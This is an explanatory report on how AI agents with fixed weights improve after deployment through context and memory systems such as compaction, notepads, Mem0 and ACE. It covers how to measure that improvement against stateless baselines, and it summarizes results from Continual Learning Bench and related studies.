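# How fast deployed AI agents improve through memory and context, and how to measure it

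## How an agent with fixed weights can improve after deployment

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to do a job, such as repairing a program or answering a question about sales records. Engineers call the software that runs the model the harness. It supplies the tools, decides what text the model receives at each step, and stores files. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write its next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two harnesses for programming work.

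A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and normally doesn't change after release. An agent that has worked for a company since March therefore has the same weights in June, but it may do the job noticeably better.

An agent with fixed weights can improve because its behaviour also depends on the text it is given, called the context. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. This probability is written $p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid c)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the context. Training changes $\theta$. In deployment $\theta$ stays fixed, but $c$ changes constantly, and a different $c$ produces different behaviour. For example, a model shown three dates in an odd format will usually write the fourth in the same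 format, even if nobody trained it to do so. A change in behaviour that comes from the context, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this effect to attention, the part of the network through which earlier tokens influence the processing of later ones.

The length of $c$ is limited by the context window, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. For its long runs, *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, set the window at 200,000 tokens for some models, 256,000 for others and a million for Claude Opus 4.8. A million tokens is several long novels, but an agent that reads program output for hours can fill even that, so the harness has to choose what goes in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic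 AI* (2026) calls this choice "context engineering" and describes it as happening on every pass through the loop. The harness gathers documents, tool outputs and stored memories, shortens the bulky ones, and divides the token budget so that the model has room to reply.

When the session ends, $c$ is lost. Anthropic, in a post that VentureBeat quotes, described each new session as starting "with no memory of what came before". A lesson from one session can help in a later one only if it is put back into the context window or has produced something the agent can find, such as a working script in a folder.

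### A database with unfamiliar conventions

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that shows the problem on a small scale. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the columns opaque names, such as `prc` for price and `vrf` for verified purchase, and planted irregularities in the data. Prices for electronics are in whole cents, while prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory SQL queries. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong answer scores zero.

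Suppose each question is one day's work, and an early one asks for the average price in electronics. The agent finds the `prc` column, averages it, and reports $4,950. It is told that the answer is wrong and scores zero. On the next question about prices, it looks at individual rows first, sees an ordinary cable at 1299, and works out that the column is in cents. Some days later, it divides by 100 without checking. If it now needs one query instead of five, its score on such a question rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

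An agent can't improve this way if it starts each day with no record of earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues write the behaviour of such a stateless system as $\pi(x_t)$, because its response depends only on today's question $x_t$. They write the behaviour of a stateful system as $\pi(x_t, \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$, where $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier questions and their outcomes. Without that record, an agent has to rediscover each time which table belongs to electronics and what `vrf` means.

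After question 20, the designers add a column, `prc_v2`, with updated electronics prices and leave the old `prc` column in place. A query against `prc` still runs and returns plausible but outdated prices. The agent therefore needs to drop the lesson about which column to read, but keep the lesson about cents or at least know to test it again. Remembering everything equally well isn't enough to do this.

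### Ways of carrying experience forward

The simplest method is to keep the full history in the context window. The harness records every question, query, result and verdict in order, and the model receives all of it at every step. At question 19, the history still contains the wrong answer about prices word for word, along with the row that showed prices were in cents. Nothing has to be removed until the window overflows. Problems can start earlier, though. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that also proposes a framework, cites evidence that performance can fall sharply as the text grows and depends on where in the text the relevant fact sits. The model must also notice without help that a statement from question 3 no longer holds at question 23. Even so, in the test by Asawa and colleagues, keeping the plain history matched or beat purpose-built memory systems.

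When the context window is nearly full, the harness can use compaction, in which a model summarizes the older material and the summary replaces it. Claude Code and Codex both do this automatically. The model then reads the summary instead of the original at every later step, so anything the summary omits is permanently lost unless a copy exists elsewhere. For example, "Price formats vary by category" may accurately summarize twenty questions' work, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to know which category is in cents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that condensed memory can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action requires while still scoring well on tests of general recall. Some harnesses take precautions against this, such as OpenClaw, which can prompt the agent to save important facts to files before compaction begins, according to AAIF's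 *Agent memory*.

With a notepad, the model decides what to keep as it works, instead of when space runs out. In the version that Asawa and colleagues tested, the model updates a set of structured notes at each turn, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next step. The notes are short, so reading them takes little compute, but the model has to judge what will matter before it knows the later questions. After a wrong answer about electronics prices, for example, a useful note would be "electronics: divide `prc` by 100", whereas "answered the electronics price question, was wrong, be careful with prices" leaves out how to correct the error.

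Retrieval systems let the model read only some of its notes at a time. A well-documented example is Mem0 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for conversations that run over weeks. The paper's motivating example is a user who says she is vegetarian, talks about programming for hours, and then asks what to have for dinner. *Mem0* argues that a larger context window only postpones the problem, because the one relevant sentence ends up surrounded by thousands of irrelevant ones.

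Mem0 writes memories in two stages. First, a language model receives the latest pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and (in the paper's configuration) ten earlier messages, and extracts a list of candidate facts. For each candidate, the system then finds the ten most similar facts in its store by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. The language model receives the candidate with these ten facts and chooses one of four operations: add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new one contradicts, or do nothing. Mem0 also retrieves memories by similarity. In the set-up of Asawa and colleagues, the ten most relevant memories are added to the context at each new step.

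The lesson about cents can therefore get lost at several points. The extraction stage may miss it. If the store already holds "prices are in dollars", from a question about office products, the model may mistake the new fact for a contradiction and delete a true statement. Even if both facts survive, a question about "typical spending on headphones" may not resemble either closely enough to retrieve it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this last case "functional forgetting": the entry still exists, but it ranks too low for the agent to see it. Chhikara and colleagues also describe a variant that stores facts as a graph of entities and relations, and marks an outdated relation as invalid instead of erasing it. This is appealing for a database that changes halfway through, because the agent could still find out what used to be true.

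ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, returns to a single document that the model reads, but controls changes to it much more carefully. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, developed it after seeing a failure in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its entire store of advice after each task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the store had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the store into 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model reached with no stored advice. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is a single case, but it clearly shows the risk of rewriting the whole store at once.

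Their remedy is a playbook of separate bullet points. Each bullet holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, with an identifier and counters for how often it has proved helpful or harmful. One language model fills three roles. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context and flags bullets that helped or misled it. The Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns these into a few short entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook without a language model, so no model can overwrite the whole playbook at once. The clean-up step can still lose information, because it removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, and two bullets that differ only in "cents" and "dollars" have very similar embeddings. False lessons are arguably a larger danger, because the playbook preserves them just as it preserves true ones.

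An agent that stores its memory in a directory of files can choose its own format. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, edit, rename and delete files in a folder that persists between sessions. Its standing instructions are to check the folder before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that its context window might be reset at any moment. The database agent could keep one file per product category, with the date it last checked each fact. For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent set up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In each later session, it reads both at the start and updates the log at the end. It marks a feature as done only after testing the whole feature, because overstated progress would mislead it in every later session.

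The agent opens files on demand, so the store can be far larger than the context window. Files can also complement compaction by keeping details that a summary would drop. The main weakness is that the agent has to maintain the files itself. It may fail to write something down, skip the file that matters, let the folder fill with useless notes, or leave a line about `prc` unchanged after the migration. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted version in which several agents share a store, an audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can undo some of these mistakes by rolling changes back.

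All these methods write during a task or just after it. Offline consolidation happens between sessions, when a separate process reviews and rewrites what has accumulated. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming", and Mahes, a product manager at the company, introduced it as a research preview in the talk *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) describes dedicated agents that read session transcripts in a batch, look for patterns, and propose improvements to the stored memories, which working agents then read in later sessions. Comparing many sessions can reveal patterns that no single session could, such as agents making mistakes with the cents column in six of them. As with any summary, though, merging six specific notes into one general rule can remove the specifics. A later section covers developers'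 reports of dreaming's results.

The main alternative is to update the weights by training the model further on its experience, so that it can use what it learned without reading notes. Such updates cost more, are harder to inspect or undo, and can damage abilities the model already had. They are outside the scope of this report.

### Three rates of improvement

People say that agents "learn faster" and may mean any of three quite different things, each with its own units.

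An agent can improve within a single task over several hours. *EdgeBench* contains 134 tasks, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and receiving feedback. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. It gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth, so any figure in points per hour needs to state the interval it covers.

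The database agent improves over a sequence of tasks. On its learning curve, the horizontal axis counts tasks and the vertical axis shows the score on each one. The score might be the share of the query budget saved per question or, in the poker task from the same benchmark, the profit per hand. Asawa and colleagues also report the gain, which is how far each score exceeds that of the same system with its memory wiped. The curve doesn't measure elapsed time, so it would look the same whether forty questions took an afternoon or forty working days.

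Measuring improvement from one model release to the next means comparing models with different weights. *EdgeBench* defines learning speed as the points an agent gains within two hours on a fixed set of 18 tasks, and plots it against each model's release date. Of the three rates, only this one has a doubling time in calendar months, because only this one is plotted against calendar dates. ByteDance Seed estimates that learning speed doubles about every three months.

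That number describes how learning speed changes from one model to the next. A company that runs the same agent for three months has no reason to expect it to learn twice as fast at the end, because the weights haven't changed; to get the faster learner, it has to replace the model. Twice the learning speed also doesn't mean twice the score, which can't go above 100. And the estimate comes from separate runs on separate tasks, so it doesn't measure how much an agent carries over from one job to the next. A new model could improve a great deal within each task and still forget the cents column by the next day.

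In practice, the rates of improvement from new weights and from memory get mixed together. When a company upgrades the model behind its database agent, it usually keeps the agent's folder of notes, so the new model starts with everything the old one wrote down. If scores then jump, part of the gain comes from the new weights and part from the old notes. Running the new model once with the folder and once without it would show how much the notes contribute.

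## How to tell learning from prior ability, luck and easier tasks

Suppose the database agent averages 0.45 on its first ten questions and 0.70 on its last ten. It may have learned how the database works, but there are other possible explanations. The last ten questions may have been easier. With only ten questions in each group, two lucky answers could account for most of the rise. The company may have started allowing a second attempt after a wrong answer, or switched to a newer model halfway through. If the agent had scored 0.70 from the start, that would only show that the model was already good at exploring databases.

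An extra attempt alone can noticeably raise an agent's score. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that they have to pass in order. It compares agents that get one submission per level with agents that also get diagnostic feedback and a second submission after a failure. The second setup raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. Part of that gain may be learning that helps on later levels. But part of it comes from fixing the same piece of work, and passing on the second try also gives the agent access to a level it would otherwise never have reached. The agents kept their memory in both setups, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

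### Why recall tests aren't enough

Many tests of agent memory consist of questions about the agent's history. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, cut long texts into chunks, fed them to agents in order, and asked about the content. In one of their tests, a later chunk contradicts an earlier fact, such as the country in which someone created a tool, and the agent has to answer with the newer version. An agent that fails this test will probably also struggle after a database migration.

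Passing a recall test proves much less. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four conditions for an experience to improve later work: the record survives, the agent retrieves it, the agent uses it in its reasoning, and doing so improves the result. A recall test mostly checks the first two. The database agent could correctly answer "In what unit does the electronics table store prices?" and still report an average price of $4,950 an hour later, because a question about averages didn't prompt it to apply what it knew. The survey cites evidence of this kind of gap in models that could say a fact had changed but still based their final answer on the old one.

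Hu and colleagues also include a category closer to learning, in which the agent sees thousands of labelled examples, such as bank customers' messages sorted by purpose, and has to label new ones. The agent is given the correct labels, whereas a deployed agent more often has to work out what went wrong from a complaint or an error message. Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryBench*, criticize earlier memory tests for leaving out such feedback. They divide 11 public datasets into training and test cases and let a simulated user react to the system's answers on the training cases, for example with a written criticism, a "like", or a click on "copy". They score the system on the test cases, for which it has had no feedback. Without that separation, the system could raise its score by memorizing corrected answers.

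### Running the same agent without its past

The most direct control is to run the same agent on the same tasks with its past removed. Let $r_t^{sf}$ be the reward that the stateful run earns on question $t$, and $r_t^{sl}$ the reward of the stateless run on the same question. Asawa and colleagues define the gain as

$$g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}.$$

If question 31 is unusually easy, it is easy in both runs, so the subtraction removes that effect. It also removes the effect of the model's prior knowledge of SQL. If both runs use the same model version, a model upgrade can't explain the difference either. The remaining difference comes from the accumulated experience and chance.

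The six tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* use different units, so before averaging across them Asawa and colleagues divide the mean gain by the room for improvement above the stateless score:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{sf} - \bar r^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}$$

Here $r_{max}$ is the highest average reward a system could get on the task. The paper cites a precedent in education research, Richard Hake's 1998 survey of six thousand physics students.

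Suppose two agents attempt a task with a maximum score of 1. Agent A scores 0.60 without memory and 0.70 with it, so it has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40, a normalized gain of 0.25. Agent B goes from 0.20 to 0.44, so it has gained 0.24 of a possible 0.80, a normalized gain of 0.30. B learns more, but a company that only needs forty answers this week should choose A because its score is higher.

B's lead in learning depends on the maximum and starting scores used in the calculation, though. If nobody could score above 0.85 on this task, A would have gained 0.10 of a possible 0.25 (40%) and B 0.24 of a possible 0.65 (37%), which puts A ahead. A also leads if the evaluator measures both agents from one fixed reference score, such as 0.50, instead of from each agent's own stateless score.

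| Agent | Stateless | Stateful | Normalized gain, maximum 1.00 | Normalized gain, maximum 0.85 | Score relative to a fixed reference of 0.50, maximum 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

This matters for real benchmarks because the maximum is often a judgement call. For the database task, Asawa and colleagues set it at 1.0, which an agent reaches only by answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries. An agent can hardly count the verified purchases in a table without querying it, so the practical maximum is closer to 14/15, or 0.93. For poker, they simulated an expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards, and used that expert's average profit of 9.49 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand as the maximum. A maximum that agents cannot fully reach favours those that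 start low, as B does in the table.

A separate measure, normalized reward, does use a fixed reference, with GPT-5.4's stateless score as its zero point. It measures the stateful agent's overall performance, whatever the source of its ability. Normalized reward and normalized gain can rank the same two systems differently. With the notepad method, GPT-5.4 had a higher normalized reward than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.0% versus 3.5%) but a lower normalized gain (7.8% versus 18.2%).

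A high gain can also come from a poor baseline. In one task, the agent reads five studies of a fictional disease and predicts survival for 36 groups of patients. The notepad agent with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of the twelve systems on this task but also the lowest reward. Its reward was negative, which means its predictions were worse than giving every group the study's average survival. The gain was large because its stateless predictions were even worse. If an agent instead starts at 0.95, it has only 0.05 left to gain, so a chance difference of 0.02 becomes a normalized gain of 0.40.

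Even a solid gain doesn't show which part of the agent's past was useful, because a persistent session contains the conversation, the agent's notes, and any scripts it left in its folder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends further runs to narrow this down. If a memory system does no better than the plain history, the benefit may come just from having more text in the context. If it does no better than a fixed set of reference documents, accumulating experience added nothing. The evaluator can also switch off writing to memory and reading from it separately.

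*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given notes from relevant earlier tasks with agents given shuffled notes or none. The agents worked through a series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use. The shuffled notes served somewhat like a placebo, since they gave an agent advice to read but not the advice that fit its problem. The relevant notes changed the agents' first solutions and how they searched for better ones, but didn't consistently improve the final results.

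### What a task must offer a learner

A stateless control is of little use if the tasks contain nothing to learn. Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for admitting a task to their benchmark. First, an agent must start well below the maximum score, and general training must not be enough to close the gap. Second, the problems must share a structure that is hidden from the agent, such as the `prc` column being in cents, and knowing it must help on many of them. Third, working on early problems must produce information that is useful later, such as an error message or a verdict on the answer.

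A sequence of forty tasks from an ordinary benchmark usually fails these conditions. Benchmark designers want diverse, independent tasks, so solving task 12 gives an agent almost no help with task 13. Many of the tasks also test knowledge that a strong model already has from training. Even an agent with a perfect memory would improve very little on this sequence, so an evaluator can't judge an agent's memory from a lack of improvement.

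*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared planned task sequences, in which a later task can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow from an earlier one, with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee such reuse. The planned sequences showed much more clearly which memory designs learned well. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished between the designs, but they could reveal cases where memory made an agent worse.

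Evaluators can sometimes use existing tasks to measure learning if they select them carefully. *Continual Learning Bench* takes its software problems from SWE-bench, a well-known collection of real bugs, but uses only 19 of them. They come from two Python projects, and the bugs in each project fall within a year of one another. The benchmark also scores a repair by how few steps the agent needed. A model that could fix every bug without memory of earlier ones can therefore still improve its score by remembering where the main module is and which command runs the tests.

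It is harder to confirm that an agent can learn the hidden structure. Two or three experts reviewed each task and judged, among other things, whether performance should improve over time. They considered the structure of the disease task learnable, but no system in the evaluation learned it. The systems may be poor learners, or twenty rounds of misleading data may be too few for anyone to learn from. Asawa and colleagues calculated the maximum for this task from the true survival model, so it is the score of a forecaster who already knows that model. A score from a person or program that had to learn from the same twenty rounds would better show whether the structure can be learned from that data.

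### Order, chance and budgets

Task order alone can change the result. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent memory system running on GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 when similar tasks came one after another and 39.63 when tasks came in random order. Asawa and colleagues therefore shuffle the questions between runs, so that each question comes early in some runs and late in others. They shuffle only within each phase of a task, since a question about a migrated database, for example, can't come before the migration. They keep the order fixed where a task depends on it.

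Another approach is to give the agent the same test repeatedly. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) does this with hidden checkpoints during 12 rounds of code repair. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, a study with Google DeepMind, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) save a frozen copy of the agent's prompts, notes and other harness files after every 50 tasks. They then test each copy on separate tasks that it never trains on, with eight attempts at each. Later tests can't be easier, because they use the same tasks. The drawback is that the agent has to do a lot of extra work just for the measurement.

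Repeated runs are necessary because a language model's output is partly random, and an early chance difference can affect everything the agent writes down afterwards. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly all their systems five times and calculated 95% confidence intervals. The two highest normalized gains, 25.4 ± 3.6% and 23.9 ± 5.7%, are too close to tell which of these systems learns more.

The stateless baseline is a weak point, though. Asawa and colleagues ran it only once per task and system because the order of questions can't affect an agent without memory, but chance can still affect its score. In their results for individual tasks, the margin of error for the gain is identical to the one for the reward, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline.

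On the software task with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained 2.98 and ACE 1.58, although ACE reached the higher total reward, 11.6 against 11.1. Subtracting gain from reward gives the score of the same model with its memory wiped, which was 8.1 under Mem0 and 10.0 under ACE. Measured from the same baseline, ACE would have had the larger gain. The baselines may differ by luck or because the two systems handle the steps within a single bug differently, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

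Qin and colleagues had an even tighter budget and repeated the comparison for only one of their five models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across three repeats, their main measure of gain varied by up to 7.14 points. That is more than GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain of 6.1 points and GPT-5.4's gain of 3.0, so the smaller gains are somewhat doubtful. They describe the variation as small relative to the overall effects, and it is small compared with Kimi K3's gain of 21.3 points.

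Both runs also need the same budget, or the stateful agent may do better just because it worked longer. Qin and colleagues gave each agent 30 minutes per problem, whether or not it could remember earlier ones. They excluded the first problem from the comparison, since no agent has any experience at that point. After seven and a half minutes, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, so the measured benefit of memory depended heavily on when the scores were compared.

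Their main measure deals with this by averaging the best score so far over the entire time budget $B$:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \big(\text{best score reached by time } t\big)\,dt$$

The score counts as zero until the agent has a valid solution. An agent that reaches a score of 0.80 after 5 minutes and then stops improving has $U = 0.80 \times 25/30 = 0.67$. If it takes 20 minutes to get there, $U$ is 0.27, although the final solution is equally good. Qin and colleagues also checked whether agents with memory did better just by trying more solutions, and found that four of the five produced fewer. They reached their first valid solution sooner, by as much as 9.2 minutes for Kimi K3.

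Equal time doesn't guarantee equal computation, because an agent that rereads a long history processes far more text. To correct for this, evaluators can let the stateless agent think longer, so that it uses the same amount of computation. They can also report the cost per point of gain. In the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash with its full history cost $7.60 for a complete run and had a normalized gain of 16.4%, or about 46 cents per point. ACE with GPT-5.4 cost $62.80 for 8.6%, or about $7.30 per point. These figures include the cost of doing the tasks themselves. A company that already runs an agent would want to know the extra cost of the memory, which could be negative if the agent saves enough queries.

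### Measuring what happens when the environment changes

An agent can have a good average gain and still handle change badly. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide their tasks into variants, which are stretches during which conditions stay the same, such as the database before and after its migration. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of questions that come first in a variant and $\mathcal{W}$ all the others, with $f_\mathcal{B}$ and $f_\mathcal{W}$ as their shares of the total. The normalized gain then splits into two parts:

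$$\hat g_{stab} = f_\mathcal{B}\,\frac{\bar r^{sf}_\mathcal{B} - \bar r^{sl}_\mathcal{B}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}, \qquad \hat g_{plas} = f_\mathcal{W}\,\frac{\bar r^{sf}_\mathcal{W} - \bar r^{sl}_\mathcal{W}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}$$

On the first question after the migration, the agent has had no feedback about the new database. If it does better there than the same agent without memory, older knowledge must have helped, and the gain counts as stability. On later questions it can also learn from new feedback, and the gain counts as plasticity. Stability can be negative, for example if the agent goes straight to the outdated `prc` column when an agent without memory would have checked the schema first.

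Stability and plasticity need careful interpretation here because only 2 of the 40 questions in the database task come first in a variant, and one of them is question 1, when the agent has no past experience to use. Suppose an agent gains nothing on question 1, 0.20 on question 21 and an average of 0.25 on the other 38 questions, with a stateless average of 0.20. Its stability is then $0.05 \times 0.10/0.80 \approx 0.006$ and its plasticity $0.95 \times 0.25/0.80 \approx 0.297$. Almost all of the gain counts as plasticity, even though much of what helps on question 35 may be something the agent learned on question 3 and retained.

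Chen and colleagues define plasticity and stability differently from Asawa and colleagues. Their agents train on one group of tasks after another, without being told when the group changes. Plasticity is how much better the agent does on a group's separate test tasks at the end of training on that group than it did with its original harness. Stability is minus the sum of two losses: how far performance on a group falls below its original level before the agent trains on that group, and how much of the later improvement disappears by the end of all training. Stability in this sense is never positive, whereas in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues an agent with useful old knowledge has positive stability. Stability scores from the two studies therefore can't be meaningfully compared.

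The kind of change between tasks also matters. In one sequence by Chen and colleagues, the agent first handles requests with missing details and has to ask the user for them. The next group of requests uses the same tools but contains all the details, so the agent loses points if it keeps asking unnecessary questions. GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the agent's instructions, improved by 15.5 points on the first group and later lost 13.0 of them.

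An agent could cope with such changes by discarding everything it has learned whenever something looks different. Testers can detect this by bringing back the old conditions. In the poker task, the agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, 30 hands against an aggressive one, and then meets the first opponent again. If it kept what it had learned, it should immediately make large bets with strong hands.

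*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests expressing retention as a ratio. The evaluator measures the gain on a skill right after the agent learns it and again after a known delay and number of other tasks, then divides the later gain by the earlier one. The ratio applies only if the first gain was positive, since an agent can't forget a skill it never learned.

### What a sound measurement has to report

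Suppose a company announces that its database agent "improved by 20% in three months". To check this, a reader first needs to know the model version, the harness and the memory system, and whether any of them changed. A result for the memory system alone isn't enough, because *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing agents over simulated days and weeks, found that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory.

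The most useful numbers are the average scores with and without memory on the same questions, and the highest possible score. Readers can use these to calculate the gain with any denominator. A normalized gain alone doesn't distinguish agent A from an agent that went from 0.20 to 0.40. Both averages need several runs and a margin of error that includes chance in the baseline. The company should also state the number and order of the questions, the feedback after each one, the limit on time or queries, and the cost of both runs. If the database changed during those three months, the company should also report the scores just before and after the change.

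To get these figures, a company could repeat only a random tenth of its jobs with a copy of the agent that has an empty memory, and compare the two sets of results each month. Some kinds of improvement need a different control. An agent that works on a single task for twelve hours needs to be compared with independent fresh starts, and a comparison between successive models has to account for their different starting scores.

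## Tests on sequences of related tasks

Several research groups have tested agents on series of related tasks, most of them with a stateless control. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa et al., June 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It has 301 problems across six tasks: answering database questions, playing poker, repairing software, studying a fictional disease, monitoring radio signals and forecasting furniture sales.

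In the radio task, the agent receives 90 scans of a frequency band and reports after each one which parts of the band are in use. The band has 13 channels, but transmitters fall silent for long periods, so one scan usually shows only some of the channels. The score is the bandwidth that the report and the correct answer share, divided by the total bandwidth that the two cover together.

In the sales task, the agent forecasts five years of demand for a retailer with three stores. In each of 12 rounds, it receives last year's sales from only one store, and the retailer deletes older files. The agent's working folder persists, so it can save the data and its forecasting code for later rounds.

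Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some systems kept the full history in context, and others used a notepad, Mem0 or ACE. Claude Code and Codex each ran as one long conversation. Codex mostly went through each task only once because of the cost, and the other systems five times. The main results, averaged over the six tasks, were:

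| Method | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9% | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4% | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0% | $14.30 |
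| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8% | $15.20 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available above its stateless score. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of memory. With the same full history, the gain ranged from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6. More expensive models weren't better at using their history. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% at half the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.7 (19.5%), though the two Claude models' margins of error overlap.

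### Where the agents learned

These averages hide very large differences between tasks. Asawa and colleagues also give total scores for each task, and dividing each gain by the room above the stateless score produces the following normalized gains:

| Task | Problems | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Full context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | Median of 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 71% | 57% | 42% | 55% |
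| Database | 40 | 25% | 24% | 36% | 22% |
| Radio signals | 90 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 19% |
| Software repair | 19 | 23% | 7% | 27% | 6% |
| Poker | 120 | 3% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Fictional disease | 20 | 7% | −2% | −3% | −2% |

Nearly half of the winning system's average comes from the sales task, which is the shortest. Without it, the average would be 16% instead of 25%. Sonnet's sales forecasts improved by the third round and then stayed good. Much of this gain probably comes from simply having more data, since an agent that saved its files can compare several years and stores, while a stateless agent has to estimate growth from one store's sales in one year.

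The agents still sometimes used feedback poorly. After a score of 0.945, one agent concluded that its forecasts for New York had been too high and predicted flat sales of about 230 king-size bed frames a year. It then scored 0.936, decided that its forecasts had been too low, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over four years. The designers had given each group of products a constant growth rate, so the agent would have done better to average over everything it had seen than to react to the latest score.

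The radio task mainly rewards keeping a complete list. Without memory, all twelve systems scored almost exactly 19.8 out of 90, presumably because they could only report the signals in the current scan. With its full history, GPT-5.4 reached 46.2. ACE gained just 0.02 points on the entire task, possibly because its playbook is designed for strategies and lessons, while the agent needed a running list of channels.

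On the database task, stateless agents often scored zero on a question, and memory helped mostly by preventing these failures. Claude Code gained the most, rising from 8.2 to 22.1 points out of 40. A later section covers Anthropic's own reported runs on this task.

The evidence from software repair is mixed. Asawa and colleagues describe Sonnet's learning curve as overlapping with the stateless one, but their totals give it a normalized gain almost as large as in the radio task. Four of the other systems did worse with memory than without it. The test had only 19 bugs and one baseline run per system, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

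Agents learned hardly anything at poker, although each opponent followed a fixed strategy that an observant player could exploit. Sonnet 4.6 won 2.6 big blinds per hand without memory and 2.8 with its full history, far below the simulated expert's 9.5. With a notepad, it won only 1.0. A later section examines this and other cases in which memory made an agent worse.

The disease task is hard for a different reason. The agent never learns its score, so it can improve only by combining studies that use different column names and have different biases. In the fifteenth study, one agent found that the data lacked the variables it needed for 28 of the 36 patient groups. It had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, but it dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted the same survival figures for all 28. It earned 0.005 points, compared with an average maximum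 of 0.162.

### Plain history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems, which their results support for ACE but not for Mem0. ACE gained less than half as much as full context with the same model and cost more than three times as much. Mem0 tied with full context on GPT-5.4, gaining 20.2% compared with 20.1% at the same cost.

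Mem0 did better than full context on the database and software repair tasks, where a few relevant facts are often enough, but worse on sales and radio signals. Mem0's limit of ten memories per step may be too low for a report that has to list 13 channels.

With GPT-5.4, a single bad task makes the notepad look much weaker than full context. The notepad's normalized gain was −48% on the disease task but averaged 19% on the other five. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its gain was slightly higher than full context's, 9.4% against 6.2%.

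Asawa and colleagues have since revised the figures on their leaderboard. In late November 2026, it showed 22.4% for Mem0 with GPT-5.4 and 18.9% for full context, and the notepad's gain with the same model had doubled to 15.6%. Sonnet 4.6 with full context and Claude Code were tied at 24.1%. The original claim now looks too strong, although full context remains a simple baseline that no memory system has clearly beaten.

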